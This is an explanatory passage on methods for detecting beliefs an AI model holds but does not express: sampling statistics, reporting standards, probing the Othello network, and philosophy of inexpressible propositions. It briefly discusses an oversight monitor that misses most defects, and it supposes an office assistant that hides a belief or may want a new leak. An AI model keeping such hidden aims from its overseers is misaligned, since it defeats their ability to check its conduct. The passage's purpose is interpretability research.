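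What the tester should hold back depends on the claim. To test whether the model believes some propositions on the list, the tester can hold back half of the list. If the model believes 100 of the 5,000 propositions held back, the expected total is 335 hits, still 5.5 standard deviations above the 250 expected if it believes none. All propositions about the same pair of people should go into the same half, or the second half will partly repeat the first. To test whether the model believes one particular proposition, the tester instead needs new evidence about that proposition, such as fresh wordings, new conversations and a decision task that played no part in selecting it. Testing on held-back material does not correct a wrong false-positive rate, because the same error affects both halves.

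### When the tests find nothing

Suppose the tester draws 300 of the 10,000 candidates at random, follows up every hit and finds that the model believes none of the 300. The formula given earlier for answers that never appear also applies here, and for large n it simplifies to about 3/n. The tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the model believes less than about 1 per cent of the list, which could still be nearly 100 candidates.

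This assumes that the tests would have caught every belief in the sample. If the procedure catches only a share s of them, the limit becomes 3/(s × n). A procedure that requires a proposition to pass all three earlier tests catches 73 per cent of beliefs, which raises the limit to 1.4 per cent, or 137 beliefs. If the procedure caught only 20 per cent, the limit would be 5 per cent, or 500 beliefs. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a real monitor about this weak, a language model that checked the work of automated agents and recognised roughly a fifth of the known kinds of defect. The paper warns that a rate near zero from such a monitor does not show how common the defects are, and that no statistical correction can recover the true rate when the monitor flags nothing.

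For a negative finding, it therefore makes sense to follow up every proposition that any test marks. Three independent tests used this way would miss only one belief in a thousand but produce about 1,400 false hits on the full list. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* gives a smaller example with a screening test for bowel cancer. If the errors were independent, counting a positive on either of two tests would raise the share of cancers caught from 90 to 99 per cent but lower the share of healthy people correctly cleared from 90 to 81 per cent.

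The tests can also miss several beliefs for the same reason. Suppose the tester puts the entire list through the three tests in sequence and nothing passes all three. Each belief the model holds has a 27 per cent chance of failing, so if the misses are independent, the chance that three such beliefs all fail is only 2 per cent. But if the model's training suppresses every belief in the same way, either all of them fail or none do, and the chance of finding nothing stays at 27 per cent however many there are.

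Even with perfect tests, the 3/n limit applies only to the list from which the tester drew the sample, not to beliefs outside it.

### What to report

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state their controls, their uncertainty and the scope of their claims. For unexpressed beliefs, readers need to know at least the following:

- Prompts tried: the wordings, languages and sampling settings, and the number of replies to each prompt.
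- The list and its source: how many propositions it contains, who or what wrote them, which subjects it leaves out, and how the tester drew any sample.
- Error rates and where the tester measured them: the miss rate and false-positive rate with their margins of error, the statements behind them, and how closely those statements resemble the candidates. This includes any probes and cut-offs that the tester tried and dropped.
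- Independent checks: which other tests agreed, what training data or methods they have in common with the first, and the results on held-back material and on a control model.
- The finding claimed: that the model believes a named proposition, that it believes some propositions on the list, or that it believes at most a stated share of them. With 670 hits, and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent measured on 10,000 well-matched statements, the office tester could claim that the model believes some propositions on the list, but could not yet name one.

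## Beliefs that no available sentence expresses

The methods described so far all depend on English sentences. The tester asks a question, writes candidate statements of the belief, or uses an activation reader that outputs English. These methods work as long as people have words for what the model believes, even if the model has none. They may fail if people lack the words too. It may also be that no fact determines which proposition the model believes, in which case a larger vocabulary would not help.

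### A network that can only name moves

The Othello network in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) cannot assert anything about the board, because its vocabulary has only 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can put a tile. (The four centre squares are full from the start.) The researchers trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top choice of next move was illegal 93.29 per cent of the time before training and 0.01 per cent afterwards. They could still train a probe because they had a sentence to test, "There is a black tile on e4".

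A network trained on Othello games represents the board in terms closer to "There is a tile of mine on e4" than to "There is a black tile on e4". Linear probes for black, white and empty squares were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, and only more complex probes did well. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) instead used linear probes to test whether each square held one of the current player's tiles, one of the opponent's, or nothing. The best accuracy rose from 75.0 to 99.6 per cent, compared with 61.8 per cent for always guessing a square's most common state at that point in the game. A tester who had only linear probes and the sentence about a black tile might have concluded that the network barely kept track of the board.

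Nanda and colleagues also changed the represented board by adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations. When they changed a tile's colour, the network's preferred moves averaged 0.10 errors against the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations alone. But in the second half of a game, the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. It may have a shortcut that doesn't need every square, so the represented board is probably not the only thing that determines its moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that all learned similar features of the board.

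### The chess program that brings its queen out early

A belief that people can easily put into words may have no separate representation in the system. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a programmer who said that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". An opponent can use this remark to prepare to chase the queen, but no part of the program represents that proposition. The habit comes from the combined effect of parts that do other things.

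It would be hard to train a probe for such a belief. Probes learn from differences between activations, and if the program always favours an early queen, there are no contrasting examples. A probe trained on positions with and without the queen out would only learn to detect where the queen is. Comparing the program's moves with those of other programs would be more informative.

Whether the program has this belief depends on whether interpretationists or representationalists are right. Dennett, who sides with the interpretationists, holds that attributing a belief to a chess computer is a good theory if it makes sense of the computer's play, as Mind Hacks' *Dennett on chess and artificial intelligence* (2007) explains. A representationalist could answer that the program has only a habit. Chalmers holds that a system can have propositional attitudes even if its design is not built around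 them, so on his view the program could have the belief without a separate symbol for it.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and infer a belief from what is only a tendency. They found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model flatters the user. Chalmers points out that someone can flatter people without having the concept of flattery. The feature may therefore reflect a tendency to flatter, and finding it would not show that the model believes it should flatter anyone.

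### Two readings of "there is some p"

If people have no words for a model's belief, then there is some p that the model believes but that no human sentence expresses. Whether this can be true depends on how we read "there is some p".

On one reading, which logicians call substitutional, the phrase generalises over sentences. A claim that some p meets a condition F is then equivalent to an endless list of alternatives, one for each sentence of the speaker's language:

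F(snow is white) ∨ F(grass is green) ∨ F(Ahmed distrusts Ben) ∨ …

On this reading, the Othello network can still have an unexpressed belief, because "There is a black tile on e4" is an English sentence and so is on the list. But an English speaker could never be right in claiming that a model believes something no English sentence expresses, because each alternative would use an English sentence to state that belief.

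On the other reading, the phrase generalises over propositions themselves, so a proposition can be a witness even if nobody could write it down. One version treats propositions as things that exist independently of language. Arthur Prior preferred a version that does not treat them as things. He compared "there is some p" with words such as "somehow". If I hurt someone by stepping on his foot, I hurt him somehow, but this doesn't commit me to an object called a "how". Prior thought we can likewise generalise from "She believes that it is raining" without treating "that it is raining" as a name. Timothy Williamson and other philosophers working on higher-order logic have since developed this approach.

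An obvious objection to the substitutional reading is that languages differ in what they can express. Hofweber (2018), in *Inexpressible Properties and Propositions*, gives the example that Ancient Greek had no expression for tasting better than Diet Pepsi. English is presumably not the last word either, so later languages may express things that it can't. Hofweber replies that an ancient Greek with a Diet Pepsi in front of him could have said "tastes better than this". To cover such cases, he lets the sentences on the list contain variables that stand for any object, whether or not it has a name:

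∃x [F(x is pink) ∨ F(x is heavier than Ben) ∨ …]

Testers, too, can refer to things by pointing to them. If a model has worked out that the same person wrote two anonymous emails, a tester who has no name for that person can still write "The author of this email also wrote that one".

### Are there propositions people cannot express?

Some propositions are inexpressible only because they are too long. Hofweber's *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?* (2018) gives the example of the distances between all the grains of sand on Earth. There are about 10²⁴ grains, so nobody could finish a sentence listing the distances, but each distance would be easy to state. A model could have a belief like this about thousands of small regularities in how a user types. A tester could state and test parts of it.

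Hofweber's question is whether any propositions would remain out of reach even with unlimited time and memory. He gives four arguments that some would:

- Human minds developed to deal with medium-sized, fairly stable objects, and there is no reason to expect them to be able to represent everything else.
- A honeybee can represent where nectar is but not that there is an economic crisis in Greece. Other creatures could be as far ahead of us as we are of the bee.
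- Every sentence is a finite string of words from a finite vocabulary, so one could number all the sentences 1, 2, 3 and so on. One can't do this with the real numbers, and for each real number r there is the fact that r is a real number. So there are more facts than sentences.
- If people could express every fact, the limits of human thought would coincide exactly with the limits of reality, and it is hard to see what would explain this.

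Of these comparisons, the one with the bee applies most directly to AI. Training a network on protein sequences or traffic data may do little to make it form the concepts that people use.

Anyone who had a name we lack could teach it to us, so a missing name is not a serious obstacle. Hofweber thinks the deeper limit would be structural. "The road is icy" attributes a property to an object, but "The car skidded because the road is icy" also needs the connecting word "because". Expressing some facts might require forms of combination that no human mind has. IAI's *The metaphysics of talking to aliens* mentions a language invented by Jorge Luis Borges that has no noun for the moon, only a verb like "to moon". This difference is mild, because verbs are familiar and English can roughly imitate the sentences.

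All four arguments assume that propositions are independent of language. If the substitutional reading is correct, "People can express every proposition" generalises over sentences they already have, so it is true, at least if pointing is allowed. The counting argument then fails because the variable x can stand for any real number. The comparison with the bee fails too, since no creature could represent a fact that people can't. Hofweber recognises that this can look like a trick, but thinks there is good, though not conclusive, reason to accept this view of propositions.

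Suppose a state inside a model guides its choices, but no English description predicts when the state will be active. Philosophers may disagree about whether the state is a belief that people can't express or not a belief at all. The tester's practical problem is much the same either way, because the tester doesn't know what the model will do.

If there are inexpressible propositions, people might never come across one. Hofweber explains this with whole numbers. Adding, subtracting or multiplying two whole numbers always gives another whole number, so a creature that knew only these operations would never discover a half. A list of candidate propositions has the same limitation, because combining English sentences with "and", "or" and "not" only produces more English sentences. But a tester who can read a model's activations may still find a state that no sentence on the list accounts for.

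### What alien content might look like

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) imagine a community where people have begun to die younger. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic records for the cause. It picks out a factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be a known parasite, or it might be something that doesn't fit "disease", "violence" or any other category people use. Even if it fit no existing category, people would know that the system was sorting things by whether they had the factor.

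In another of their examples, a system draws maps and is free to improve its own methods. It might adopt an unfamiliar geometry, mix distances in space with distances in time, and use symbols that each have meaning only in relation to all the others. People might eventually fail to recognise the result as a map. They would not know whether any part of it named an object or attributed a property, so they could not begin to translate it.

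A little evidence comes from real models. Cappelen and Dever discuss a 2023 study by Bills and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to describe what activates hundreds of thousands of neurons in the much older GPT-2 XL. One neuron responded to expressions of certainty such as "beyond a shadow of a doubt", but also to the word "police". GPT-4 tentatively linked another to truth, skin or sun. Only a small fraction of the neurons got descriptions that accounted for much of their behaviour. The researchers suggested that some neurons might represent concepts that people have no words for, such as statistical patterns that help in predicting text.

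The result doesn't show that they do. A neuron can help represent several ordinary concepts, and GPT-4 may have described some neurons badly. Cappelen and Dever themselves warn against inferring what a model thinks from such findings. At most, the study shows what a first sign of alien content might look like.

### Describing what nobody can state

When no sentence expresses a belief exactly, a tester can still approximate it, for example by describing the situations in which the state is active. Suppose a state in the office assistant is active for 300 of 10,000 emails. The tester finds that "The writer is about to resign" fits 310 emails, including 270 of the 300. The description covers 90 per cent of the emails for which the state is active, and the state is active for 87 per cent of the emails it fits. The tester may find a better description by examining the 30 emails it misses and the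 40 it wrongly includes.

A tester can also look for one sentence that is narrower than the belief and another that is broader. If the state is always active when someone writes that they have accepted another job, and never active when the email has nothing to do with work, its content lies somewhere between "this person has accepted another job" and "this email is about work". Cappelen and Dever similarly suggest that we could partly understand an alien content if it overlaps with one of ours, as a description of a painting captures some of what the painting shows.

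Even a perfect match between a description and the state would not show what the state represents. If every email from someone about to resign is also from someone who has recently updated their CV, the state might represent either fact. The tester can write emails that fit only one of the two descriptions, but this works only for descriptions that someone has thought of. Cappelen and Dever allow that people might not be able to grasp a system's category from any list of the things the system puts in it.

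The other main approach is to find which choices the state influences. If strengthening it makes the assistant copy files and postpone meetings with the writer, then "The writer is about to resign" describes its role fairly well. Cappelen and Dever suggest matching contents by role when translation is impossible. For example, "Ouch" expresses pain without reporting it, so it does not mean the same as "I am in pain", but the two are related closely enough that someone who used only one could make sense of the other.

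If no existing description works, people could invent a new way to write the belief down. Chalmers suggests that a log of a system's thoughts may need new notation for propositions that neither our language nor the system's can express, though even new notation might capture them imperfectly. For perception, he mentions specifying mathematically what it represents. He also notes that a map-like representation can be true or false without being built like a sentence. He says its content could be specified as a spatial structure or as the set of possible situations that fit it.

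Simply adding a name is easier but achieves less. A tester could define "gloobish", a word Cappelen and Dever made up, as having whatever feature the system detects when its red light flashes. People could then use the word without understanding the feature. But the word would mean what the system's state means only if they stood in the right relation to the system, and it is unclear what that relation is. Hofweber raises a similar problem for whole propositions. If someone could name an inexpressible proposition N, the sentence "N is true" would be equivalent to it, and everything would become expressible too easily. He therefore excludes names for propositions when he asks what people can express.

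A name would still let the tester record when the model treats N as true and whether its behaviour becomes more dangerous at those times. But nobody could independently judge whether N was true, so the tester could not train a truth probe in the usual way, on statements known to be true or false.

### When the evidence fits more than one belief

Sometimes several sentences fit a model's internal state equally well. The Othello network is a simple example. If we swap the letter and number in the name of every square, e4 (fifth letter, fourth number) becomes d5 (fourth letter, fifth number). The starting position looks the same after the swap, and every legal game is still legal, so the games in the training data are equally good records of play on the mirrored board. A pattern of activations that means "There is a black tile on e4" on the ordinary reading means "There is a black tile on d5"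 on the mirrored one. The probes are just as accurate and the interventions work just as well on the mirrored reading, and nothing in the network or its moves favours either one.

W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson raised a more general form of this problem about interpreting people. An interpreter assigns beliefs and desires to someone to make sense of their behaviour, but more than one assignment may fit equally well. In the earlier example, an assistant that keeps a draft away from Ben may believe that Ben is the leaker and want to protect the draft, or believe that Carla is the leaker and want a new leak. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, written for a 2026 conference, applies the argument to AI agents. If incompatible sets of beliefs and desires fit all the evidence, a thought log will partly reflect the choices of whoever interprets the system.

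One reply is to require that the assignment make the agent as rational as possible. If the emails incriminate Ben, an assistant that believed Carla was responsible would be bad at weighing evidence, so the first interpretation is better. This helps in many cases, but several assignments may fit even an ideally rational agent. The Othello network, for example, is equally rational on both readings of the board. The requirement can also credit an irrational model with more coherent beliefs than it has.

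Another reply is to use evidence about internal structure, which David Lewis allowed interpreters to consider and Davidson did not. Chalmers notes that the information a state carries is a good guide to its content in perception but a poorer one for abstract concepts such as democracy. The way a system uses the state, meanwhile, often leaves several interpretations open. Many theories therefore combine information and use. A probe and an intervention could show that the assistant has a state that responds to evidence against Ben and leads it to avoid him, which would be strong evidence against the interpretation involving Carla. These methods would not help with the mirrored board, because the internal facts there fit both readings equally well.

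The remaining option is to accept that a model has beliefs only relative to an interpretation. This is sometimes harmless. Davidson compared different interpretations to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature. The two readings of the Othello board are harmless in the same way, as long as the tester keeps to one of them. But the choice of interpretation matters if acceptable interpretations disagree about whether the assistant wants a leak.

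A tester could then report only beliefs that appear in every acceptable interpretation. But the model may have an unexpressed belief on every interpretation without there being any one proposition that it believes on all of them. If Bᵢ(p) means that the model believes p on interpretation i, and U(p) means that it would not assert p, then

∀i ∃p (Bᵢ(p) ∧ U(p)) does not imply ∃p ∀i (Bᵢ(p) ∧ U(p))

Suppose the assistant would not name either suspect, and the two interpretations are the only acceptable ones. Under either one, the assistant has an unexpressed belief about who leaked the document. But there is no fact about whether that belief is about Ben or Carla, so further tests would not produce a name.

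### What the surroundings contribute

The mirrored board is a problem only if a belief's content depends entirely on facts inside the system. According to externalism, it also depends on facts outside. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its seas and rivers is XYZ instead of H₂O. A person on Earth and their double on the other planet can be alike inside, yet their beliefs about what they call "water" are about different liquids. Similarly, the Othello network's token "e3" may refer to the square e3 because the people who prepared its training games used it for that square.

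Some philosophers object that content borrowed in this way belongs to the people it is borrowed from, and that the model has no beliefs. Cappelen and Dever reply that human beliefs depend on outside sources too. Someone who thinks that quarks come in three colours can do so because other people gave the word "quark" its meaning. They argue that borrowed content shouldn't prevent models from having beliefs, since it doesn't prevent people from having them.

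Externalism also means that a probe's score alone doesn't identify a belief. Suppose someone copies the office assistant and all its emails into a simulation where the people are invented. The original and the copy have the same activations and make the same choices, so every internal and behavioural test gives the same result for both. But the original has a belief about a real man called Ben, and the copy may not.

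Chalmers describes three ways to deal with this. The tester can include facts about the surroundings in the evidence, although it may be unclear which facts matter or how to find them out. The tester can consider only "narrow" content, which depends only on what is inside the system. Or the tester can use outside facts where they are available and a description otherwise, such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water". For the two assistants, a suitable sentence would be "The person these emails call Ben leaked the document". Both copies can believe this and act on it in the same way, even though only one is reading about a real person.
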